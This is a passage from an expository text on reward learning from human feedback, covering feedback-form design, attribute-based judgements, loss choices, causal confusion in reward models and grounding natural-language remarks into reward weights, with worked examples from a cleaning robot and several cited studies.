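The mushroom task also requires no planning, because one choice doesn't affect the next. *Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025) used ten video games in which earlier choices do affect later ones. Participants played a game, then wrote whatever advice they liked for someone who had never played it. With 40 people in each condition, those who read human advice needed a median of 2.25 attempts, compared with 4 for those who learned alone.

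The researchers also built an artificial player that learns from the same messages. It considers several possible sets of rules for the game, and a language model estimates how likely a person who believed each set would be to write the message. The player gives more weight to rules that make the message likely and to rules that fit what happens during play. This is the pragmatic listener's method with free text instead of a menu. Advice cut the artificial player's median attempts from 2.5 to 1.25.

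People's messages covered much more than descriptions of reward: 88% contained information about how the game worked, 74% about how to lose and 64% about how to win. "Light blue can transform green into them" is background information under the working definition used here, yet it could save a player several lives. Longer messages and those with detailed winning conditions helped most. The artificial player had more trouble with general strategies and with analogies such as "orange is like terminator".

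About 11% of the messages contained mistakes. In one game, a person and an artificial player who had read a false warning about green blocks avoided them completely for the first three rounds, while others touched them about five times. A description applies everywhere, which makes a correct one more useful than an instruction, but a wrong one can last longer than a wrong instruction because it can also stop the learner from finding out that it is false.

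Colas and colleagues didn't vary the horizon. Every writer addressed a newcomer who would play alone, a situation in which the model predicts that people will give general information. The results show that people can supply such information in their own words and that an agent can use it, but the direct evidence for the switch from instructions to descriptions comes from the menu experiment.

### Designing the feedback form

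For most reward-model training the horizon is very long, because the policy will act on the feedback in thousands of situations that the person never sees. A form for that purpose should ask mainly for descriptions. A user correcting a robot or a software agent halfway through a job is closer to H = 1 and should be able to give an instruction without explaining it. For the cleaning robot, a form that serves both purposes could contain the following:

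- A statement of where the feedback will apply, such as "The robot will clean this hall again, then twelve other rooms on its own." The mushroom guides had this information for every tourist, and annotators often don't.
- Separate boxes for "What should it do here?" and "What was good or bad about this run?" The system can carry out the instruction now and treat it as weak evidence about later rooms, while taking the description at face value.
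- A choice between "only here" and "in other rooms too" beside each answer. This costs one click, and the listener told the true horizon did almost as well as the one that inferred it.
- A list of features that the robot can detect, with pictures or a replay, plus a space for anything missing. If the person can't see what the robot responds to, the form should ask for a demonstration instead.
- An optional question about the surroundings, where someone could mention that the carpet takes a day to dry.

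The form can also direct a person's attention to whatever the robot is least certain about. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot looked for features that varied widely across a person's demonstrations. If someone carries a cup past a laptop at a different distance each time, they may not care about the distance, or they may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. The robot named the feature, for example by saying "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asked for more demonstrations. In a study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after this explanation than with no guidance or after only watching the robot. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) puts a similar sentence before a set of comparisons. A feedback form could include the question "The robot can't tell whether noise matters to you.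 Does it?" "No" would be an acceptable answer, since it is also useful to know which features the person doesn't care about.

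## Encoding judgements about attributes

When a person ticks "noise" on a list of faults, software doesn't have to interpret language, because the designer wrote the list and already knows which measurement "noise" refers to. Researchers use the term "attribute" for a feature that people name and judge in this way. The designer still has to store the judgement in a usable form and decide how it should change the reward model.

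### A standard record

In *RLHF-Blender*, Metz and colleagues designed a single record for every kind of feedback, so that software can store ratings, comparisons and descriptions together. It has four parts:

- Target: the behaviour that the feedback is about. This can be one state, a segment (a short stretch of a trajectory), a whole episode or everything the agent does.
- Level: a flag that marks the feedback as being about an instance or about a feature.
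- Content: an evaluation, an instruction, a description or nothing intentional. A description consists of an annotation and either a state or a mask, which selects part of a state.
- Metadata: the time, the user and any extras, such as how confident the user was.

Three remarks to the cleaning robot might look like this:

| Part | "3 out of 10" | "You wet the carpet" | "Wet mop on carpet is bad, −2" |
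|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Route A | Route A | Everything |
| Level | Instance | Feature | Feature |
| Content | Evaluation: 3 | Description: mask for wet mop and carpet, "bad" | Description: mask for wet mop and carpet, −2 |
| Metadata | User, time | User, time | User, time |

The target shows whether a description is general or about one run. The annotation is less well defined and can be a number, a word or just a mark of importance. The format also allows two ways to store the −2, because Metz and colleagues count a ranking of features as an evaluation. One team might record it as the annotation of a description and another as an evaluation with the feature flag. Anyone who merges their data without checking for this will miss the second team's judgements when searching for descriptions.

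### What a description requires of the reward

The record doesn't determine how a reward model should use the number. Under the 2025 definitions by Metz and colleagues, a description assigns a number *v* to a set of state features *f* and action features *g*, and a descriptive preference ranks two such sets or calls them equal. Each of these places a constraint on the reward function r:

description: r = v for every state and action with features (f, g)

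descriptive preference: r(anything with the better set) ≥ r(anything with the worse set)

The constraint for descriptions requires any state in which a wet mop is on carpet to have a total reward of −2. This is stricter than the linear model, where −2 was only the weight of a carpet crossing, the amount it adds to the total. Suppose the owner also says that finishing the hall is worth +3, and the robot finishes the hall with its wet mop on the carpet. A linear model adds the two and gets +1. The constraints require the same state to be worth both −2 and +3, which is impossible, so a model that minimises the squared error predicts 0.5.

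Metz and colleagues largely avoided such conflicts in their simulated experiment, where each description was the average of a cluster of complete states and actions. But a person who names one attribute leaves the rest of the state unspecified, so it usually makes more sense to treat the number as a contribution to the reward.

### Three ways to train on one judgement

Suppose the record is "wet mop on carpet is bad, −2", but the reward model currently gives 0.4 to a state with the wet mop on the carpet and 0.1 to the same state with the mop lifted. The model ranks the two states in the wrong order, and there are at least three ways to correct it.

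Regression treats −2 as the correct score for the carpet state:

loss = (−2 − 0.4)² = 5.76

A generated comparison turns the description into a preference for the state with the mop lifted. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the model gives that preference a probability of 1 / (1 + e^0.3), or 0.426:

loss = −ln 0.426 = 0.85

An inequality requires the lifted-mop state to score higher by some margin, such as 0.5, and penalises any shortfall:

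penalty = max(0, 0.5 − (0.1 − 0.4)) = 0.8

The sizes of these losses aren't comparable. The more useful differences are in how each method changes the scores and when it stops.

| | Regression | Generated comparison | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss now | 5.76 | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Part of "−2" it uses | Sign and size | Sign | Sign |
| Scores it pushes on | Carpet state | Both states | Both states |
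| Loss once the scores are −2 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| When it stops | Carpet state reaches −2 | Never completely | Gap reaches 0.5 |

Regression assumes that the person and the model use the same scale, including the same zero. This is a poor assumption for a model already trained on comparisons, which leave the zero undefined. Adding 100 to every score would raise the squared error from 5.76 to about 10,486, while the comparison and inequality losses wouldn't change. Those two losses do depend on the size of a unit, so a margin of 0.5 means little unless the designer knows how widely the scores normally vary.

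The magnitude of a score such as −2 may also not be very reliable. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) argue in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* that people are notoriously unreliable at putting precise numbers on their preferences. A cautious designer could encode the sign as an inequality and use the numbers only to rank attributes, so that a fault marked −2 must carry a larger penalty than one marked −0.5.

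The methods also make different assumptions about what the person didn't mention. Regression has no target for the lifted-mop state. In a neural network, the same parameters affect both scores, so lowering one may lower the other and leave the order wrong. The other two methods assume that everything except the mop stays the same. Two states that differ only in the mop are easy to create in a simulator or a table of features, but much harder to create with camera images. If the software instead pairs the carpet state with any state in which the carpet is dry, it also applies the person's remark to every other difference between the two states. For example, if most of the dry-carpet states show the robot parked at its charger, the model may learn that parking is good.

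Metz and colleagues used regression for descriptions. For descriptive preferences, they used cross-entropy, the same loss as for comparisons. Earlier, in *RLHF-Blender*, they had suggested using descriptions as constraints that require the predicted reward to rise when a desirable feature is present.

### Asking for more or less of an attribute

Attributes such as softness and speed come in degrees, unlike "wet mop on carpet", which is either true or false. To use such attributes, a system has to determine how much of the attribute a run shows and how much the person wants. Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2022), in *Relative Behavioral Attributes*, divided this work between engineers and users. In their example, a household robot should walk more softly and take smaller steps at night. Its owner may not be able to define soft walking but can tell when the robot should walk more softly.

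The engineers work first. They put video clips in order, for instance from the heaviest footsteps to the softest, and a network learns to score softness. The Bradley–Terry formula works here too, with "softer" in place of "better":

P(clip 1 is softer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(softness of clip 1 − softness of clip 2))

They then train a reward model that takes a target strength for each attribute as an extra input. This step needs no more human labels. The software picks one clip as the target and two others as candidates, then labels the candidate whose attribute scores are closer to the target's as the preferred one. Repeating this with many targets trains the model to reward walking that matches the target, whether soft or heavy.

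The user then watches the robot and asks for more or less of an attribute. The software searches for the right target level much as someone guesses a number from the hints "higher" and "lower". A request such as "softer" is closer to an instruction than a description, because the user may want soft steps only tonight.

Guan and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks with nine attributes between them. For each task, they drew 20 target behaviours that weren't in the training clips. A trial succeeded if the robot came close enough to the target within 500 pieces of feedback. The table shows the most successful attribute method on each task and the average amount of feedback used in its successful trials.

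| Task | Attribute feedback: success | Pieces of feedback | Comparisons: success | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes | 100% | 3.1 | 100% | 162 |
| Lifting with an arm | 100% | 2.5 | 60% | 160 |
| Moving like a snake | 85% | 4.2 | 5% | – |
| Walking | 100% | 3.8 | 100% | 85 |

Each user answers far fewer questions, but this depends on the engineers' earlier work. Learning the walker's two attributes took about 200 clips, ranked on each attribute. If engineers had to establish a complete order from pairwise judgements, they would need at least 1,245 answers per attribute, or about 2,500 for both. Each new user gives about 81 fewer answers, which would offset the engineers' answers after roughly 31 users. The effort is therefore worthwhile for a product with thousands of owners, but not for a single laboratory robot. The clips were synthetic, so the experiment doesn't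 show how consistently people would order real ones.

Most failures occurred at the extremes, such as very soft or very reckless movement. In one failure, the software raised the target for step size from 18.51 to 18.62, but the steps didn't get longer and the search got stuck. The network that measured attributes was accurate even at the extremes. The weak part was the reward model, which has to work for an almost unlimited number of possible targets.

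Guan and colleagues also built a version that edits one attribute at a time. Given a clip and the request "softer", it rewards the smallest noticeable increase in softness and penalises changes to anything the user didn't mention. Attributes are easier to add in this version because the reward model doesn't need a target for each one. However, engineers have to find pairs of clips that differ by a small step in just one attribute, and they may disagree about what counts as small. This version generally succeeded less often, and it sometimes returned the original behaviour unchanged.

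### Attribute labels from crowdworkers

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, collected similar judgements from people with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning. Annotators watched two four-second clips of a simulated two-legged walker and chose left, right or equal for each of five attributes. Speed, stride and torso height are easy to see. The other two were "humanness", meaning similarity to human movement, and "leg preference", meaning favouring the left leg over the right. The answers did not show whether more of an attribute was better. The dataset has 4,000 such pairs, so it can hold up to 20,000 attribute judgements.

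Training followed the same plan as the work by Guan and colleagues. A network learned to score the five attributes from 0 to 1, and software then labelled pairs of clips according to which was closer to a chosen target. Suppose the target is a speed of 0.2 and a softness of 0.9, and the clips have these scores:

| Clip | Speed | Softness | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.6 | √(0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.32 |
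| B | 0.6 | 0.9 | √(0.4² + 0²) = 0.40 |

Clip A ranks higher, although B has exactly the right softness. A user who cares mainly about quiet footsteps would choose B. The distance formula weights every attribute equally, which neither the annotators nor the user agreed to.

The formula also needs a number for attributes the user hasn't mentioned. To make the walker fast, Yuan and colleagues set speed and humanness to 1.0 and the other three attributes to 0.5. A value of 0.5 is sensible for leg preference, where it means using both legs equally, but for stride it means medium steps, so the reward model will give a fast walker a lower reward for taking long ones. A better system would let users choose "don't care" and leave that attribute out of the distance.

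The resulting policy could move faster, take longer strides or hold its torso higher, depending on the target, and it changed its speed and height when the researchers changed the target partway through a run. In a blind test, five people watched clips made with humanness targets of 0.1, 0.6 and 1.0. All five identified the most human-like clip, and four identified the least human-like. The experiment shows that crowdworkers can supply usable attribute labels, but Yuan and colleagues didn't train a policy for the same goals on ordinary comparisons, so it's unclear whether the extra questions are worth the effort.

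Clear instructions probably matter as much as the choice of questions. Yuan and colleagues tested three annotation setups for ordinary comparisons of driving clips. One group of annotators saw only a task description, a second also saw five examples with an expert's analysis, and a third had the examples plus a filter that discarded inaccurate work. Each addition improved accuracy, and agreement with experts eventually reached 98%. An attribute such as "humanness" is more open to interpretation than a collision, so annotators probably need examples even more when judging it.

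### Judging groups of states without naming them

People can sometimes see that a group of situations is good or bad before anyone has named what they have in common. Zhang, Carroll and colleagues (2022), in *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking*, built an interface for judging such groups. It displays 2,000 states as points on a map and puts states close together if they look alike or if the current reward model scores them similarly. The user hovers over a point to see a picture of that state, draws loops around clusters of states that seem equally good, and ranks the clusters.

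The software then turns the ranking into comparisons between individual states. If someone ranks five clusters of 20 states, each of the 10 pairs of clusters produces 20 × 20 comparisons, for a total of 4,000. Many of them are nearly identical, so they contain much less information than 4,000 separate answers would.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much human time the method needed to match the best result from comparing states one pair at a time:

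| Simulated task | Cluster ranking | Single comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Moving an arm to a point | 1,330 seconds | 3,345 seconds |
| Standing a cheetah on its head | 1,800 seconds | 12,489 seconds |

In a third task, where a swimmer had to curl into a horseshoe shape, both methods quickly reached the best possible result. Simulated people supplied most of the feedback. Their single comparisons were always correct, while their cluster rankings contained some errors, which gave the single comparisons an advantage. A real person also tried the interface on the arm and swimmer tasks and did about as well as the simulated people or better.

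The researchers first asked people to give each cluster a number, but people found this difficult, and ranking worked better. That is another reason to be careful with regression on a value such as −2. The interface also shows only still pictures, so it can't collect judgements about movement. For example, a single frame can show that the cheetah is upright, but not that it is doing a backflip.

Metz and colleagues cite cluster ranking as a possible way to collect descriptions from people. It would produce something close to a descriptive preference, since the user judges two kinds of state, but the user never says what the members of a cluster have in common. If a user draws a loop around pictures of a wet mop on carpet, and all of them were also taken near the front door, the ranking would count against doors as well as wet carpet.

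### When the important attribute is missing

A named list avoids that ambiguity, but no list contains everything people might care about. Bobu and colleagues point out that a more powerful model doesn't solve this problem. A neural network that receives only carpet crossings and minutes can combine them in complicated ways, but it can't represent a dislike of noise.

Suppose the cleaning robot's list of attributes omits noise, and its owner hates noise. How easily the designer can detect the omission depends on how noise varies across the recorded runs. If short and long runs are equally likely to be loud, two runs with the same carpet crossings and minutes can get opposite judgements, and no model that uses only this list can predict both. The error then shows up in held-out judgements, which the designer keeps out of training to test the model. If noise alone decides one comparison in five,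 the model will get about half of those wrong, and its accuracy will level off at about 90% however much data the designer adds.

The more dangerous case is a robot that is loud whenever it hurries, because the model can then use the length of a run as a substitute for noise. It predicts the held-out judgements almost perfectly while learning that long runs are good. Nobody notices this problem until the robot gets a quieter motor and still takes an hour to clean the hall.

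*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this reward confusion and cites a similar problem in the video game CoinRun. The coin was always on the right during training, and agents learned to run to the right instead of getting the coin.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, measured how misleading held-out judgements can be. For each of three simulated robot tasks, they trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons that software generated from a known true reward. The models had access to all the information that determined the preferences.

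| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly every recorded run brought the spoon towards the patient's face from the front. The model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, so it gave a higher reward for moving the spoon behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, fast joint movement was slightly more common in good runs. The trained arm folded up and spun far faster than any arm in the data, and the model gave this behaviour a reward of 45, compared with 3.4 for the policy trained on the true reward.

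Tien and colleagues also tested what happens when the reward model's input lacks a feature it needs. In one version of the feeding task, the input included information about the food, and the resulting policy succeeded in 97% of trials. Without that information, success fell to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy that also lacked the information, but was trained on the true reward, succeeded in 99% of trials. The failure therefore came from the reward model, which couldn't learn what people wanted without information about the food.

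Low held-out accuracy that doesn't improve with more data is therefore a useful warning, while high accuracy proves little if the test runs came from the same source as the training runs. In some of the experiments, models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse policies than models with 98.5%. There are two better tests:

- Collect pairs that separate attributes which usually occur together, such as a loud slow run and a quiet quick one.
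- Train a policy, show people its runs beside known good ones, and check whether they agree with the reward model. In all three of the main tasks, the learned reward preferred its own failing policy to the successful one.

### Adding the missing attribute

Adding attributes to the list can do harm, because a reward model may use an irrelevant attribute as a substitute for one that matters. In the reaching task, the policy got worse almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant features that the reward model received. It is therefore useful to record when a person says an attribute is irrelevant, as in "Noise doesn't matter to me." Hwang and colleagues had a language model mark which features were relevant to a person's request. They tested this on 242 possible preferences over five features, such as the distance from a laptop and the angle of a mug. Their reward models matched or outperformed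 models that received the request as an extra input, because those models easily picked up accidental patterns.

Some missing attributes are combinations of information that the model already has. In an experiment by Tien and colleagues, a robot had to scratch an itch by touching the right place, moving far enough from its last point of contact and not pressing too hard. The reward model received all the measurements needed to work this out, but neither more data nor a larger network helped. Performance improved sharply when they added a single feature, "scratched". Software computed that feature for them, but a person would need to teach it to a household robot.

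In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), a robot asks for help when a person's correction doesn't fit any of its existing features. Suppose someone pushes a robot arm away from a laptop, and the robot has no feature for closeness to laptops. The person teaches it the feature with feature traces, for instance by guiding the arm from above the laptop to a comfortable distance. Each earlier state in a trace has more of the feature than each later one, so a trace of 20 states provides 190 comparisons without the person giving any numbers. The robot adds the new feature to its list and then estimates how much weight to give it.

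Bobu and colleagues (2022) extended this to tasks in which the robot starts with no features. On a real robot arm, the method learned features that closely resembled the correct ones. When only one feature was missing, teaching it separately gave a reward that worked better in new situations than one learned directly from raw measurements. The results were less clear when novices taught every feature in a simulator, because their traces were noisier.

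Feature traces also take effort. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, compared three methods on a real robot arm with a simulated teacher. When one or more features were missing, the method from *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* received 10 traces for each, but the new method, which combines demonstrations, corrections and preferences, performed better. Naming and teaching an attribute isn't always the quickest way to get good behaviour, although the robot can reuse the feature in later tasks.

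In *Asking Smarter Questions* (October 2026), the robot asks only about features already on a list of candidates, so it could ask how much noise matters only if it can already measure noise. The method in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (October 2026) tries to revise the list using spoken or written corrections, and alternates this with adjusting the features' weights using demonstrations. A remark such as "that's too loud" can add an attribute that was not on the list, while a demonstration shows how much speed the person would give up for quiet.

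## Turning free remarks into reward estimates

Someone who comes home to a wet carpet will say something like "ugh, the carpet's soaked again" rather than select a feature named "wet mop on carpet". The robot's software has to work out which feature they mean, whether they like it and how far to change the reward. Researchers call the first step grounding, which means linking words to the features, actions or trajectories they refer to. To do this, engineers used to write word lists and fixed rules for each task. Language models can now do much of this work, although they make mistakes of their own.

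### Advice about actions

Some of the earliest systems learned from advice about what to do. In *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1994), an observer watched an agent learn and occasionally made suggestions in a simple programming language. The system built each suggestion into the neural network that estimated the value of the agent's options, and further training refined it. The advice significantly raised the agent's expected reward, whether the observer gave it early or late in training.

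Ten years later, *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice* (Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues, 2004) let people give English advice to simulated soccer players trying to keep the ball from their opponents. The plan was to translate each sentence into a rule with a condition and an advised action, such as "if an opponent is close, pass", and add the rule to the learning agent.

Both methods take instructions. A player with the passing rule knows when to pass, but not why the coach thinks holding the ball is bad, so the rule won't help it choose between two possible passes. Someone also has to decide in advance which conditions and actions the formal language can express.

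### Remarks that locate a mistake

Ling and Fidler (2017), in *Teaching Machines to Describe Images via Natural Language Feedback*, used remarks about mistakes instead. Their system wrote captions for photographs, one phrase at a time. Online workers judged 9,000 captions and found mistakes in 5,150. For 4,174 of these, workers wrote a sentence about one mistake, highlighted the phrase that contained it and corrected the phrase. If the caption was "a cat sitting on a sidewalk", a worker might write "There is a dog on a sidewalk, not a cat."

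During reinforcement learning the system keeps writing new captions for the same photograph, and nobody has commented on those. A second network therefore compares each new phrase with the old remark and labels it correct, wrong or not relevant. For the remark about the dog, the labels are:

| Phrase in a new caption | Label | Value |
|---|---|---|
| "a cat" | Wrong | −1 |
| "a dog" | Correct | +1 |
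| "on a sidewalk" | Not relevant | 0 |

The network learned these labels from the workers' highlights. The highlighted phrase was an example of "wrong", its correction was an example of "correct", and everything else was "not relevant". The value then goes into the reward for that phrase:

reward for phrase = reward for whole caption + λ × value

The reward for the whole caption measures how many words and word sequences it shares with captions that people wrote or approved, and λ sets how much the remark counts. The second term identifies which phrase lowered the caption's score, which the score alone can't show.

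The labels were right 74.66% of the time, which was accurate enough to help. In one comparison, each model trained on roughly one caption per photograph, and a combined measure of caption quality gave these scores:

| Training material | Score |
|---|---|
| Independently written captions | 104.93 |
| Workers' corrected captions, where available | 105.50 |
| Corrected captions and feedback sentences | 106.03 |

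About half of the improvement came from the corrections and half from the sentences. Most of the sentences also contained a correction, since around nine in ten of those about a wrong word gave the right one. The improvement was only about 1%, and each remark affects the captions of only one photograph. The labelling network receives only text, not the picture, so "not a cat" can't help it evaluate a photograph of another animal.

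### From a chat message to feature weights

If a learner converts a remark into weights on features, the remark can affect its behaviour wherever those features recur. Sumers and colleagues built such a learner in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* and designed it to accept whatever a teacher typed. Their game had four corners containing 20 objects, and each object was worth between −10 and 10 points. A learner had eight seconds to collect objects, enough time to reach one corner, and then the teacher could send chat messages. An object's colour determined whether its points were positive or negative, and its shape determined their magnitude, but only the teacher could see the points.

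The program processes a message in five steps:

1. It splits the message at punctuation marks. "Good job, but top left would have been better" becomes two remarks.
2. It classifies each remark as evaluative, imperative or descriptive. The classifier learned from 685 hand-labelled remarks, using the words and pairs of neighbouring words in each. Its F1 score, which combines missed labels and false ones, was 0.86 out of 1.
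3. It measures sentiment with VADER, a ready-made program for social media posts that returns a number from −1 to 1. The researchers multiplied this by 30, so "I think Yellow is bad" has a sentiment of −16.
4. It finds the target features. For praise or criticism, these are the features of the objects the learner has just collected. For an instruction, they are the features of the objects in the corner it mentions. For a description, they are the features the teacher named, which the program finds with a list of synonyms such as "magenta" and "violet" for pink. It then scales the feature counts so that they add up to 1.
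5. It updates its estimate of the weights, using the sentiment as a noisy measurement of what the target features are worth.

The last step is Bayesian linear regression. The program assumes that

sentiment = (share of feature 1 × weight 1) + (share of feature 2 × weight 2) + … + noise

and keeps a mean and a variance for every weight. The mean is its best estimate and the variance measures its uncertainty. Each weight starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 25, which gives it a 95% chance of lying between about −10 and 10. The noise has a variance of 0.5.

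In a simplified game with three colours and no shapes, "Yellow is bad" has one target feature, so its share is 1. The update averages the old estimate and the new measurement, and gives each a weight of one over its variance:

new variance = 1 / (1/25 + 1/0.5) = 0.49

new mean = 0.49 × (0/25 − 16/0.5) = −15.7

The learner is now nearly certain about yellow and knows nothing new about the other colours.

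Now suppose the learner collects two blue objects and one pink one, and the teacher writes "Keep it up excellent", which has a sentiment of +17. The shares are 2/3 for blue and 1/3 for pink. Before the remark, the variance of this mixture is 25 × (4/9 + 1/9) = 13.9, and the noise brings it to 14.4. Each weight then moves in proportion to its share:

blue: 17 × 25 × (2/3) / 14.4 = 19.7

pink: 17 × 25 × (1/3) / 14.4 = 9.8

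| Remark | Weight | New mean | New variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yellow is bad" | Yellow | −15.7 | 0.49 |
| "Keep it up excellent" | Blue | 19.7 | 5.7 |
| "Keep it up excellent" | Pink | 9.8 | 20.2 |

The praise leaves much more uncertainty about each colour because it measures only a weighted total, two thirds of blue plus one third of pink. The estimate of that total is no less precise, with a variance of 0.48, about the same as for yellow. But the praise doesn't show how much each colour contributes, so pink might be worthless and blue excellent, or the other way round.

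A later description can settle that. If the teacher adds "pink is bad", with a sentiment of −16, pink's mean falls to −15.4. Blue's mean rises from 19.7 to 31.8, although the teacher hasn't mentioned blue, because blue must now account for all of the earlier praise. Multiplying the sentiment by 30 puts these means well outside the game's real range. That does little harm here, since only the relative sizes of the weights decide which objects the learner collects.

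This method models sentiment and noise crudely. VADER scores the emotional strength of the wording, so "excellent" changes a weight more than "good" does, even if the teacher uses the two words interchangeably. The method also assigns every remark the same noise variance, however vague the remark is.

### Tests with human teachers

The program needed realistic messages, so the researchers had 104 pairs of people play ten levels of the game, which produced 1,040 messages. The percentages given earlier for each form of feedback come from the program's classifier. Teachers mostly described features at the start and switched to praise as the learners improved. When learners did badly on the sixth level, teachers went back to describing features.

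This order makes sense given the arithmetic above. A description can be about anything on the screen, while praise and criticism only cover objects the learner has collected, and a beginner may not have tried the good ones.

The researchers then recruited 148 more people to teach three versions of the artificial learner. The "literal" version follows the five steps. The "pragmatic" version adds two rules about what teachers leave unsaid:

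- If a remark has no detectable sentiment, treat it as mildly positive, with a value of 15. A teacher who types only "pink circles" probably means that pink circles are good.
- After each update, lower the weights of all features that the remark didn't refer to. Teachers are likely to mention what matters, so whatever they leave out is probably not worth collecting.

These rules are fixed, unlike the horizon model's pragmatic listener, which calculates why a helpful speaker would have chosen a remark. The rule about unmentioned features can produce wrong estimates because it also applies to complaints. After "Yellow is bad", it lowers the estimated rewards for blue and pink as well.

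The third version is a small neural network that learned directly from the human games. It predicts a reward for every feature from the words of the message and the features of the collected objects. The table gives the average score as a percentage of the highest possible score. In the first column, the learners received messages written earlier for human learners, and in the second they had a live teacher.

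| Learner | Old messages | Live teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 30.6 | 34.7 |
| Neural network | 25.3 | 35.0 |
| Pragmatic | 38.2 | 42.8 |
| Human | – | 44.3 |

The human score comes from the original 104 pairs, in which human learners had a slight advantage because they also saw how many points they had earned. The two rules raised the pragmatic learner's score an estimated 7.8 points above the literal learner's (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9). Live teaching helped more as a game went on, because teachers could respond to what the learner was getting wrong.

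In a separate test, the researchers drew remarks at random from all the human games and had the learners play 100 new levels after each one. The pragmatic learner scored 58.2 when it received only descriptions, 50.4 with only praise and criticism, and 31.7 with only instructions. The literal learner scored 40.6 on descriptions, so most of the benefit of the two rules came from filling in what teachers left out of their descriptions.

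The neural network scored 53.2 on descriptions, better than the literal program, but it got negative ones such as "yellow is bad" wrong. Teachers seldom wrote these, and the network had only 388 episodes to learn from, which the researchers multiplied by swapping colours and shapes. The network also averages the numerical codes of all the words in a phrase, which discards their order, so it treats "blue is good, yellow is bad" and "yellow is good, blue is bad" as the same. The hand-written program splits the remark at the comma and gets both right.

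### Language models as translators

The hand-written program works because the game has few colours, few shapes and four corners. A new task needs a new list of words, and no list covers every word people might use for a carpet. Researchers therefore looked for ways to learn the connection between language and rewards.

*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) estimated people's preferences from what they said when booking flights. Suppose someone says "I'd like the JetBlue flight", and that flight is expensive. The choice alone could mean that they like JetBlue or that they like expensive flights. Because they mentioned the airline, the model infers that the airline matters more and remains uncertain about their price preference. From a series of such requests, the model learned people's preferences well enough to choose flights for them in new situations.

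*Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) places robot trajectories and remarks in a shared numerical space, where a remark such as "move lower" is a shift from one trajectory to a better one. The method also learns from remarks the person didn't make. If they asked for "lower", it assumes they would prefer the lower trajectory to one shifted according to a different remark, such as "faster", and trains the reward model on that comparison with the Bradley–Terry formula. This resembles the pragmatic learner's rule about unmentioned features, and it can fail in the same way when someone wants both changes but mentions only one.

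A general-purpose language model can do the grounding without training on the task. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses one when a person physically corrects a robot and speaks at the same time. For example, a driver might turn the wheel of a semi-autonomous car away from a traffic cone and say "Stay away from the cones". The language model (GPT-4o in the experiments) receives the remark, a list of the reward's features and how much the correction changed each one. In one request it identifies the relevant features, and in another it estimates how far each feature's weight should change and how confident it is.

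The rest is a Gaussian update much like the one in the colour game:

change in weight = (s² × physical change + proposed change) / (p × s² + 1)

Here, s² is the variance assigned to the language model's proposal, and it is small when the model is confident. A larger p keeps the weight closer to its old value. p is about 1 for relevant features and about a million for the rest.

In an invented example, the driver's correction increases the car's distance from a cone by 0.4 and reduces its distance from a puddle by 0.3. A system that learns only from the steering raises the cone weight by 0.4 and lowers the puddle weight by 0.3, as though the driver wanted to be nearer puddles. If the language model marks only the cone as relevant and proposes a change of +2 with a confidence of 0.9, s² is about 0.012 and the cone weight rises by 2.0. With a confidence of 0.2, s² is 16 and the cone weight rises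 by only 0.5, close to what the steering alone would give. The puddle weight hardly changes in either case.

| Part of the method | Colour game | *QuickLAP* |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the features | Classifier and word lists | Language model marks relevant features |
| Size and direction | Sentiment × 30 | Language model proposes a change |
| Uncertainty of a remark | The same for all | Depends on the language model's confidence |
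| Context | Objects collected or in a corner | Effect of the physical correction |

In simulated driving, the researchers measured how far the learned weights were from the true ones after four corrections:

| Objects on the road | Steering only | Steering and language |
|---|---|---|
| Cone | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Cone and puddle | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| Cone, puddle and one car | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Cones, puddles and several cars | 0.32 | 0.21 |

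The error fell by more than 70% on the two simpler roads, but by only 23% and 35% on the roads with other cars. Even vague remarks helped. Averaged over the four roads, the error was 0.51 with steering alone, 0.28 with "Be careful" and 0.17 with "Steer clear of the cone". "Be careful" is informative only because the language model also receives the driver's steering as input. When the researchers withheld that input, the error rose sharply.

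The physical correction mattered more when real people gave the feedback. In simulation, the scripted remarks referred directly to features, so a version that used only the language model's proposals did about as well as the full method. The 15 non-experts who tried the driving simulator often gave instructions such as "move to the right lane", which match no feature on the list. With these drivers, the full method had a lower error than either language or steering alone. It also handled some odd cases. One participant said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle, and another said "coin" for "cone", which the language model interpreted correctly because there was a cone on the road and no coin.

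### From remarks to reward code

*QuickLAP* can only change the weights of existing features. A language model that writes code can instead turn a remark into a new reward function. Earlier systems that did this, such as Eureka (2024), worked with a fixed task and fairly clean language. Srivastava, Wang and colleagues designed *ROSETTA* (2026) to handle the casual, changing remarks people make while watching a robot.

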